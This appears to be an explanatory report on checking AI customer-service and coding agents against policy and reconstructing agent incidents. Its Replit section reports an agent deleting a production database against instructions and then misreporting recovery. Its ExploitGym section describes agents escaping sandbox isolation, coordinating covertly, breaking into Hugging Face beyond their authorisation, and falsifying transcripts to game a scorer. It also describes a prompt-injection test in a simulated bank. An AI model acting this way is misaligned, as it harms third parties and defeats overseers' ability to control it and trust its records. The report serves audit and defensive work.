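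In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal disagreed, holding that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Moffatt had a screenshot to prove what the chatbot had written, but Air Canada never submitted the contract terms it relied on.

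That chatbot only gave information. Customer-service agents can also cancel bookings and issue refunds, so companies need to check those actions against their policies, preferably before they happen.

### Testing agents with simulated customers

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents can serve customers while following a written policy. The agent receives the policy and tools for reading and changing a database of flight reservations or shop orders. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

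In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items from the same order. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves her more money. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per order, and returning the bottle saves her more, so the agent should do only that. The software compares the final database with this expected result and checks that the agent told the customer how much each option would save her.

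This scoring is fast and needs no human judgement, but it doesn't check every rule in the policy. For example, the agent must list the details of a return and get an explicit "yes" before making it. An agent that skips this step but returns the right item still passes, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

They also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent completes a task in all of k attempts, averaged over the tasks. If the agent makes n attempts at a task and c succeed, the estimate for that task is:

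pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If an agent succeeds in three of four attempts, for example, three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 50%.

An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task has only a 0.8⁸ ≈ 17% chance of completing a task in all eight independent attempts (its pass^8). An agent that always completes half of the tasks and has a 60% chance on the others also averages 80%, but its pass^8 is about 51%. A company could use this second agent for the requests it handles reliably and give the others to staff.

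In 2024, the best model on τ-bench, GPT-4o, completed 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks in a single attempt. It completed fewer than 25% of the retail tasks in all eight attempts (pass^8). Scores are much higher on the test's successor, τ²-bench. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 72% of the τ²-bench airline tasks in all four attempts, and GPT-5.4 completed 46%. Newer versions of both models have since been released.

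Flaws in the test may have caused some of the failures. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in half of the original airline tasks, and *J-tau* (2026) reports that the revised test still contains tasks that are impossible or have more than one possible outcome. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers behave differently from human ones, so a high score doesn't guarantee good service to real customers.

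### From a written policy to an executable check

A company can put its policy in the agent's instructions and hope the agent follows it, or it can turn the policy into code that checks each tool call before it runs. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at IBM took the second approach.

A language model splits the policy into small rules and links each rule to the tools it governs. It also writes examples of requests that comply with or violate each rule. A model then writes code for each rule and revises the code until it passes tests based on the examples or the model runs out of attempts. An expert can review both the rules and the code.

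When the agent requests a tool call, the code checks the call's parameters and the conversation, and looks up facts in the company's systems. If the call breaks a rule, the code blocks it and returns a message to the agent identifying the rule.

The airline policy in τ-bench shows what such code has to check. Customers can cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking. After that, they can cancel only if the airline has cancelled the flight, they are flying business class, or they have travel insurance that covers their reason for cancelling. The cancellation tool doesn't check any of these conditions.

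Suppose a customer booked an economy flight at 09:00 on 14 May. At 15:00 on 15 May, she asks the agent to cancel it because her plans have changed. The agent requests the cancellation, and the code checks four conditions:

| Condition | Source of the fact | Finding | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking is no more than 24 hours old | Reservation and system clock | 30 hours | No |
| Airline has cancelled the flight | Flight record | Flight is on schedule | No |
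| Customer is flying business class | Reservation | Economy | No |
| Insurance covers the reason | Reservation and conversation | No insurance | No |

Any one of these would be enough to allow the cancellation, but none applies. The code therefore denies the tool call and records a reason such as:

*Cancellation denied. Booking is 30 hours old (limit: 24). Airline has not cancelled the flight. Economy class. No travel insurance.*

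The reason "Booking is 30 hours old" would be incomplete, because a business-class passenger could cancel a booking of that age. The full reason is faithful because it lists the results that produced the denial, and an auditor can recompute it from the same records. However, it doesn't explain why the agent requested a cancellation that the policy forbids.

In some cases, the check should escalate instead of allowing or denying the action. For example, if the customer has already flown part of the trip, the policy requires the agent to transfer her to a person.

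### Results for IBM's guards

Zwerdling and colleagues tested their guards on the 22 airline tasks in which the customer requests something the policy forbids. The guards raised the share of successful attempts from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the share of tasks that the agent completed in all ten attempts from 22.7% to 50.0%. Showing the agent the policy again before each action raised the all-ten share only to 27.3%.

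All of these tasks involve a forbidden request, so the results don't show how often the guards refuse legitimate ones. Kang and colleagues later tested the guards on all 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, 26 of which require the agent to make a change. They compared the guards with their own method, PolicyGuard, in which a second language model reads the policy and the whole conversation before each change. The table gives the share of tasks completed in all four attempts.

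| Agent's model | No guard | IBM's guards | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

IBM's guards helped one model but hurt the other two by blocking too many legitimate changes. With Sonnet 4.6, success on the 26 tasks that required a change fell from 50% to 19%.

Kang and colleagues have a stake in the outcome of the comparison. It also covered only 50 tasks, so several of the differences for individual models could be due to chance. Kang and colleagues write that IBM's guards can't see the conversation, but Zwerdling and colleagues list the conversation among the guards' inputs, so the retest may not reflect the design that IBM described.

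Access to the conversation matters because about two thirds of the airline policy's requirements concern procedure, such as whether the customer confirmed a booking. This share varies between policies. In *PROBE* (2026), researchers could check 16 of 20 flight-booking policies with code. For the other four, including those on explicit confirmation and disclosing internal prices, they also used a language model's judgement during training.

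### Amazon's policy controls

Companies can also buy such checks. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced one on 3 March. The agent's tool calls pass through a gateway, which compares each one with the company's rules and allows or denies it. AWS emphasises that the check runs outside the agent's code, so the result doesn't depend on how the company built the agent. The gateway records each decision in an audit log, according to HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026).

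Developers write the rules in Cedar, a language for access policies, or describe them in plain English for the software to convert. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example with two requirements: only John can process refunds, and refunds are limited to "$500 or less". The matching Cedar rule checks the user's name and then tests:

context.input.amount < 500

The rule therefore denies a refund of exactly $500, which the requirement allows. AWS says the conversion software can flag rules that are too permissive or too restrictive. But a rule can be valid Cedar and still differ from the written policy by one dollar. A test refund of $500 would reveal the mistake.

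The refund rule needs only the user's identity and the amount in the request. A 24-hour cancellation rule also needs the booking time, which the agent's request may not contain. The company could write an interceptor to look up the booking time. An interceptor is custom code that the gateway runs before a tool call.

A limit on each call also doesn't limit the total refunded. An agent could issue two refunds of $450 for the same order, and both would pass. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes this problem, in which a workflow passes every check and still violates the policy. The rule would have to add up earlier refunds to prevent this in the refund example.

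### Ambiguous clauses and faulty translations

The airline policy requires the agent to list the details of a change and obtain the customer's confirmation. It doesn't specify whether one "yes" is enough when the agent lists two cancellations.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how much the violation rate depends on how the policy is interpreted. In the airline test, an agent based on a small open model violated the clauses they had encoded in 66.3% of the changes it made. The figure fell to 36.8% when they allowed one confirmation to cover several changes. An auditor who reports a violation rate should therefore state which interpretation it assumes, and the company should choose one before anyone writes the code.

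A language model can turn even a clear policy clause into a bad rule. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate customers at the start of a conversation. In Yu and colleagues' system, a language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. But the agent needs two of those tools to look up the customer, so the rule would have made authentication impossible.

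The researchers found that 37% of the rules proposed for the airline and 13% of those for the shop had structural defects of this general kind. Ordinary software can find many of these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their parameters. It repaired the authentication rule by exempting the two lookup tools.

A working rule may not mean the same as the policy it came from. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The resulting rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when the company wants to send them. Yu and colleagues found the error by applying the rule to old transcripts, where it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

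With the repaired rules in place, violations in the airline test fell from 234 of 353 changes to 3 of 116. Compliant changes fell only slightly, from 119 to 113, so the rules mostly stopped violations without preventing legitimate work.

Other researchers have had fewer problems translating policy into rules. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model wrote 16 airline rules in a single call, and the rules gave the right verdict in 32 of 33 hand-written tests. People reviewed all 45 rules in *LEANGUARD* (2026), but two were still stricter than the policy.

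### Wrong facts and missing actions

A correct rule gives the wrong result if it receives wrong facts. If the flight record doesn't yet show that the airline has cancelled the flight, the code will deny a cancellation that the policy allows. The recorded reason will accurately describe the check the code ran, but it will be wrong about the flight's status. An auditor therefore has to recompute the verdict and compare the facts with another source, such as the airline's operations log.

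Like the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, Yu and colleagues' system ignores the agent's claims, but it accepts facts from both tool results and the customer's messages. Each confirmation covers only one attempted change, so the agent has to ask again before it retries.

Checks on tool calls also miss actions that the agent should have taken. If a customer asks to cancel after 10 hours and the agent wrongly refuses, there is no tool call for the code to check. Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge this gap. To find such cases, an auditor would have to read conversations that ended without a change.

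These checks also wouldn't have caught the error by Air Canada's chatbot, because it gave wrong information without calling a tool. If a guard on refunds had correctly applied the airline's written policy and denied Moffatt's claim, the airline would still have owed him the money because of what the chatbot had told him.

### Why intent and policy need separate checks

An action can also comply with the policy but not with the customer's wishes. Suppose a customer has an economy trip and a business trip and asks the agent to cancel the economy one. If the agent cancels the business trip by mistake, the policy check will allow it, because customers can always cancel business flights.

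Yu and colleagues observed a similar problem in a simulated bank. They hid instructions in data that the agent read, telling it to send money to an attacker. Their rules blocked every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 cases, the agent sent the payment to someone the customer had paid before. The customer hadn't requested these payments, but the rules allowed payments to known recipients.

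In the reverse case, the customer clearly wants to cancel her 30-hour-old economy booking. Her request authorises the agent to try, but the airline's rules still apply.

Oracle A-Team, a group at the software company Oracle, built a prototype that separately checks whether an agent's action fits the user's request and whether it complies with policy. In its example, a user with permission to read and delete files asks for this month's sales report. If the agent tries to delete the report, the intent check blocks it because the user asked only to see the report. If the agent tries to open another team's private report, the action may pass the intent check, but the policy check blocks it. Oracle's article explains the design but reports no error rates.

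Policy checks and intent checks need different evidence. A policy check mostly compares facts in company systems with fixed limits, which suits code. An intent check has to interpret the customer's words, which exact-match code does badly. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) describes an automatic labeller that treated a booking from JFK airport as unnamed by the customer, because the customer had written "New York". A language model can make that connection, but it can also misjudge what the user authorised, as reviewers of coding agents do. In a dispute, a signed authorisation would be stronger evidence than the model's judgement or an ordinary chat log.

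Who can resolve a failure also depends on which check failed. If the intent check fails, the agent can ask the customer which trip she meant. Her confirmation can't override a failed policy check, though, and only an employee with the authority to make an exception can approve the cancellation. If a single check returned only "denied", the agent couldn't determine whom to ask.

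## Reconstructing two agent incidents from their records

After an agent has done damage, investigators have to work out what it did and why from the records it left. One person can compare the agent's account with the state of the system after a small incident, but a large incident may leave more records than anyone can read.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company whose tools let people create programs by describing them. He had told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it ran a command that deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

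Lemkin published the agent's answers on X. The agent admitted deleting the data against his instructions, wrote that it had "panicked", and told him that he couldn't restore the database. He could confirm the admission from his own instructions and the missing records. The claim about recovery proved false when he tried Replit's rollback function anyway and it restored the data.

Nobody could check the agent's claim that it had panicked. It gave that explanation after the deletion, so, like the message to Maya, the explanation couldn't have influenced the action. An auditor can treat such an account as a list of claims to test. The claim about recovery was the most urgent to test, because Lemkin would have lost his data if he had believed it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones, a protection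 that works whether or not the agent tells the truth.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, which measures whether an agent can break into a program through a specified weakness. The agent proves it succeeded by submitting a "flag", a piece of data hidden in the target. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. But the agents shared a service for installing software, and some discovered they could leave messages there.

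Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they obtained credentials for its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

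OpenAI then invited two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

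### Collecting the transcripts

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first, they received a copy of the message board and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second, they tested how much was missing from the transcripts by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the selected transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

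For the third visit, OpenAI searched for all ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board and found 1,196, which brought the investigators' total to about 1,300. They drew another 100 messages and traced 99 to an agent in the set, 93 of them to the exact action. They concluded that their agents were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample supports a slightly weaker claim, since the 95% confidence interval for 99 out of 100 starts at about 94.6%. But the second set was clearly far more complete than the first, which would have left out most of the attack.

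Some gaps remained. When a sandbox restarted, the agent lost its recent memory and the transcript lost the same stretch of activity. One agent noticed messages on the board that it had written but did not remember. The agents also communicated in a few other places, but the investigators believe these carried only a small share of the messages.

### Reading over a thousand transcripts

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It went through the full set 12 times, looking for a different behaviour each time, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or trying to alert them. For each stretch of transcript, it listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent based on the same model then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample, and wrote up its conclusions.

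The investigators read many messages and transcript excerpts themselves, mostly excerpts that the analysis agents had pointed out. They couldn't check everything, because those agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The work used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided for free.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. To reconstruct them, the investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example because it had asked the computer for the date. They assumed that the steps between two such moments were equally long:

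t = t₁ + (k / n) × (t₂ − t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the known times, n is the number of steps between them, and k is the number of steps from t₁ to the action in question. If an agent saw the time 10:00 and, ten steps later, 10:20, then the fourth step after 10:00 gets the time 10:08.

To test the method, the investigators hid a known time and estimated it from its neighbours. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to occur close together, so these tests provide little evidence of how accurate the estimates are in long stretches without any. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions. Of the investigators' times for these actions, the ten known ones were right to within seconds and the ten estimated ones to within a few minutes.

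The reconstruction is accurate enough to show that agents found Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and that most joined the attack the next day. It can't always show which agent did something first. For example, at least three agents seem to have falsified tool calls before the agent whose method spread, but the investigators note that wrong timestamps could explain this.

### What the chain of thought added

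At first, observers thought the agents had broken in to steal answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gave the same motive. This fits a list of the agents' actions, which includes downloading private datasets.

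Their reasoning and messages suggest a different main motive. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they already had the answers. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would examine their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. Using it was impossible in an estimated 30–40% of the tasks, because the weakness does not allow a break-in. The agents hoped to find records on Hugging Face that would show how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

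OpenAI was not running that check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. A list of their actions would not have shown that they falsely believed the check was running, and the attack is hard to understand without knowing that.

An analysis agent classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
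|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or transcripts. These numbers are rough because the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, and because the two motives overlap. An agent might want another's transcript either for its solution or for clues about the scorer. The message board is better evidence for the finding, since most of the activity there in the day and a half before the attack was already about ways to fool the evaluation.

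The instructions allowed each agent to use one weakness against one target, so breaking into Hugging Face was unauthorised whatever the agents believed. Their chain of thought shows that many knew this. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this awareness. They found it often, and found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task.

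The difference affects which remedy would work. Clearer instructions might have stopped agents that misunderstood their limits, but would probably have done little to stop agents that understood them and went ahead anyway.

A few agents held back. One considered the activity malicious and refused to take part. Another vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner, which it regarded as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). But 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them joined in. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

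### Falsified transcripts

The agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, which also gave them a reason to falsify the transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined, contained falsified tool calls, meaning that the transcript shows a command or result that differs from what happened. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and as far as the agents' reasoning shows, the agents wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

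The true share is probably higher. An earlier search for deception missed all the falsified calls, and the search that found the 96 overlooked at least one agent known to have falsified calls. The investigators saw no subtle or extensive falsification. If agents had done this, the investigators would have expected to find some intermediate cases too, but they acknowledge that a good enough falsification might leave no trace.

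Logged tool calls are normally good evidence because the surrounding software writes them, but here the agents had interfered with that software. How far a log of actions can be trusted therefore depends on how well the software that keeps it is protected from the agent.

The agents showed little interest in altering their chain of thought, and a search found no attempts to fool the scorer by manipulating it. This is odd, because a scorer with the full transcript would have seen their reasoning too. The investigators aren't sure why. One of their suggestions is that OpenAI avoids training on chains of thought, so the models may have learned to disregard the possibility that scorers will read them.

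As a result, the agents' comments sometimes helped expose false entries in the action record. After one test, for example, an agent wrote that the false output had appeared and the real one had not. Auditors can't rely on such comments in future, because an agent may leave them out if it expects a scorer to read its reasoning and can control that reasoning. GPT-6 Astra often could in OpenAI's tests.

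Investigators can protect themselves by comparing records that the agent would have had to falsify separately.

| Record | What it can establish | Weakness in this incident |
|---|---|---|
| Logged tool calls | What the agents did | At least 7% of transcripts contained false entries |
| Chain of thought | What the agents believed and wanted | Some of their beliefs were false, and they may have left reasons out |
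| Message board | How the agents coordinated | Agents had gained administrator access before OpenAI copied it on 20 July |
| Hugging Face's own analysis | What happened on its systems | It can't show why the agents acted |

If an agent announced on the board that it had used a stolen credential, for instance, its transcript should contain the action and Hugging Face's records should contain the login. The investigators traced messages to transcripts, but they relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for technical details of the break-in. They saw agents try to delete messages from the board but found no successful attempt.

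### A participant as the analyst

GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

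Analysis agents also overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but aren't confident they would have recognised one.

This weakens some findings more than others. The investigators could read an agent's own words to confirm that it knew the attack was out of scope. They had no similar check on Sol's report that agents rarely reasoned about deceiving people, which could be wrong if Sol was biased toward the agents and passed over examples. A model from another developer could have read a sample of the same transcripts to check for missed examples.

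### The dispute over independence

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, including the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) instead gives the start as 7 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from that date onward. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the role of ExploitGym. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident or how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and, by its own account, barred even its own researchers from using it.

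OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the chains of thought, so the investigators paraphrased others. They also changed the emphasis and tone of some passages after feedback from the company.

Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They took no payment apart from the computing credit, and OpenAI twice invited them back to fill gaps they had pointed out. They also disclose a conflict of interest. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this influenced their decisions during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

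Critics reply that an investigation isn't independent if the company under investigation limits the questions, can redact the answers and decides whether the investigators get access next time. Some want an arrangement like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate a crash. Critics also object that the investigators had to rely on a model involved in the incident, and that they saw almost nothing of how the agents had first learned to coordinate.

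These objections are strongest for the questions the investigators couldn't ask. There are good reasons to trust the main findings within the investigation's scope. The findings are unflattering to OpenAI, and the investigators measured how complete the data was instead of taking the company's word for it. But the public can't see the transcripts or the redacted passages, so readers still depend on the investigators' judgement of what was important.

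### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day. It is shorter than the investigators' report (37 pages against 91) but covers events that they could not examine. According to OpenAI's report, an agent in a training run sent the first message on 12 May, asking others to upload a file that it couldn't reach. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting forbidden access to the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that there was no need to stop it.

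On 5 July, after the shared software service had failed, OpenAI discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. The company took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders of incident response had not yet understood why the message board mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

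On this point, OpenAI's own account is more damaging than the outside investigation. It also suggests a possible cause. The research model had been in training while agents had access to an unintended message board and the internet, so it may have learned that looking for such channels helps it finish tasks. The investigators could not pursue this idea because the effects of training were out of scope.

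The two reports also describe the motive differently. OpenAI writes that the agents thought Hugging Face might host solutions and attacked it to solve their tasks. Wijk and colleagues emphasize the agents' interest in the scorer. In both accounts the agents were trying to pass the test, but a developer who read only OpenAI's report might decide to guard the answers more closely, which would not have stopped agents that could already calculate the flags.

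Where the reports agree, they don't confirm each other fully independently, because OpenAI drew on the investigators' work. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not check its claim that the guardrails in OpenAI's products would have identified the activity as unsafe. They did think the cybersecurity filters OpenAI had switched off for the test would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

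### METR's proposal for routine investigations

METR had proposed a broader kind of investigation in July 2026, shortly before its staff began work at OpenAI. As The Decoder describes the proposal, developers would routinely log incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and investigate the most serious in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them. METR had already documented 44 such incidents in a May report based on work with four developers.

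The table compares the proposal with the access that OpenAI gave.

| METR's proposal | The Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Find out whether the agents would have done worse | Out of scope |

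METR also suggests ablation experiments, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. Researchers at OpenAI could train a version of the research model without the runs in which agents used the message board. If the new model looked for hidden channels just as often, those runs were probably not the main cause. If it rarely did so, OpenAI would have good evidence for what to change.

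METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, so a narrower one would still be useful for establishing the basic facts quickly. The ablation would also require the developer's training data and a lot of computing power, so outside researchers could run it only if the developer cooperated or a law gave them access.

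## Agent records that resist tampering and show what the user authorised

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to estimate when agents had acted and account for transcripts that some agents had falsified. By then, it was too late to make OpenAI's software record more. A company that wants to answer such questions after an incident has to decide beforehand what its agents' records will contain, how to protect them from tampering, and how they will show what the user authorised.

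### Five conditions for an audit

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a company's agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it for an employee. The next day, the recipient complains that the email disclosed information it shouldn't have. The paper argues that an auditor can reach a defensible verdict only if the record meets five conditions.

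| Condition | The auditor's question | How a record could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What did the agent do? | It shows that a database query ran, but not what the query returned |
| Coverage of the whole run | In what context? | It omits an earlier email that a policy check blocked |
| Checkable policy | Did the agent comply? | It has no field for human approval |
| Attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the agent that acted, but not the one that delegated the task |
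| Integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | An administrator can edit it without leaving a trace |

They write the verdict as a list with one part for each condition:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action, c is its context, ν is the finding that it complied with or violated a stated policy, r is the responsible party or chain of parties, and σ is the protection on the record. Suppose a company requires a person to approve every email to a customer. A complete verdict might be that the agent sent the email (s) after a policy check had blocked an earlier version (c). No one had approved the email, so sending it violated the policy (ν). The agent was working for another agent on a task that an employee had started (r), and the evidence is a digitally signed log (σ).

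If the log has no field for approvals, the auditor can't establish either compliance or a violation, and Nian and colleagues call the result undecidable. Recording more events wouldn't help, because they would lack the same field. The category is useful because an auditor might otherwise mistake the lack of a recorded violation for compliance.

A log can also list every action and still be nearly useless if it omits the details needed to reconstruct them. For example, a log that lists all ten of an agent's database queries but keeps only one of the four details needed to reconstruct each has 100% coverage but 25% fidelity.

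The framework handles only rules that software can check from recorded fields, such as whether someone approved an email. In the paper's opening case, the recipient complained that the email disclosed too much, and somebody has to read it to judge that. Nian and colleagues treat rules that need this kind of judgment as an open problem, so even a record that meets all five conditions might not settle the case.

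### Evidence from existing agent systems

Nian and colleagues scanned six well-known open-source agent projects with a security tool they built, which flagged 617 problems, 269 of them as critical. In 64% of cases, an agent tool accepted unchecked input from the language model. The researchers argue that projects with such basic flaws are unlikely to keep trustworthy records.

This is weak evidence about auditability, because a security flaw is not the same as a missing log entry. The count may also include many false alarms. When a later version of the tool scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic triage classified 615 of the 680 findings as likely false positives.

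Nian and colleagues have more direct evidence that better records are practical. Their program, Aegis, checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. It blocked all 48 attacks they had prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It recorded which agent made each call, but not the full chain of delegation behind it. They have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system, and all of their evidence comes from their own tools.

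### How a hash chain exposes a change

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short value called a digest. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's digest from the entry's content and the previous digest:

dᵢ = H(contentᵢ, dᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a customer-service agent issues three refunds. A toy hash function multiplies the previous digest by 3, adds the refund in dollars, and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 0.

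| Entry | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refund of $40 | 3 × 0 + 40 = 40 | 40 |
| 2. Refund of $90 | 3 × 40 + 90 = 210 | 10 |
| 3. Refund of $25 | 3 × 10 + 25 = 55 | 55 |

Now suppose someone changes the $90 refund to $60. Its digest should be 80, because 3 × 40 + 60 = 180, but the stored digest is still 10. If the person replaces the 10 with 80, the digest of the $25 refund should be 65, but the stored one is still 55. To make the record consistent, the person has to recompute every later digest. The chain then ends in 65, so anyone who kept the original final digest of 55 can tell that the record has changed.

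The toy function is easy to cheat because changing the $90 refund to $190 would still give a digest of 10. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same digest.

### What the chain can't detect

The protection depends on someone else holding the latest digest. If a person deletes the $25 refund from the end of the log, the other two entries still form a valid chain. Only someone who kept the latest digest, 55, or has other evidence of a third refund can tell that an entry is missing.

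A hash chain also preserves entries that were false when they were written. If the agent pays out $400 but records a refund of $40, the false entry will still have a correct digest, and only a separate record, such as the payment company's, would expose the error. A chain would likewise have preserved the falsified tool calls in OpenAI's transcripts.

An action that never reaches the log leaves no gap in the chain. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) acknowledge in *Agent Flight Recorder* that the recorder they built protects the events it receives but can't guarantee that it receives them all. For future work, they suggest running the gateway for tool calls on protected hardware that can prove which code it is running. This would make the gateway harder to bypass.

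### Tests and costs of Agent Flight Recorder

The recorder stores what the agent proposed, which rules and people approved it, what ran, and what changed. It also stores the sources the agent had read, the software versions, and who delegated the task.

The software uses a Merkle tree to combine the digests of each group of 100 events into one. It hashes the digests in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one remains. To prove that an event belongs to a group, the company has to supply only seven other digests. The recorder links each group's digest to the previous group's and publishes the result on a blockchain, a public ledger that the company can't rewrite.

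Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions and measured how often each version of the system noticed.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With published digests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a conflicting history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

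There were no false alarms. The chain alone missed changes to the last event, because in this design each event's digest is stored in the next one. A chain also can't reveal that a company has shown different histories to different people, because each history can be a valid chain.

The 90% figures also apply only if the attacker leaves the later digests unchanged. An attacker who controls the log can recompute them, as in the refund example. In a dispute with the company that runs the agent, protection therefore depends on the published digests.

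Each event took a median of 48 microseconds to record, compared with 20 for a plain log, and 512 bytes to store instead of 272, or about 51 megabytes for 100,000 events. The researchers estimate that publishing the digests for 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on the Ethereum blockchain, but only $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Each digest covers 100 events, so if the agent produces one event per second, up to 100 seconds of activity is unprotected at any time. Groups of ten events would reduce this to 10 seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

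The structured fields also made the log easier to search. In a simulated attack, a text search for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant, while searching the corresponding field returned only the relevant event. But the researchers wrote the searches themselves and compared the recorder with a plain log rather than a mature audit product.

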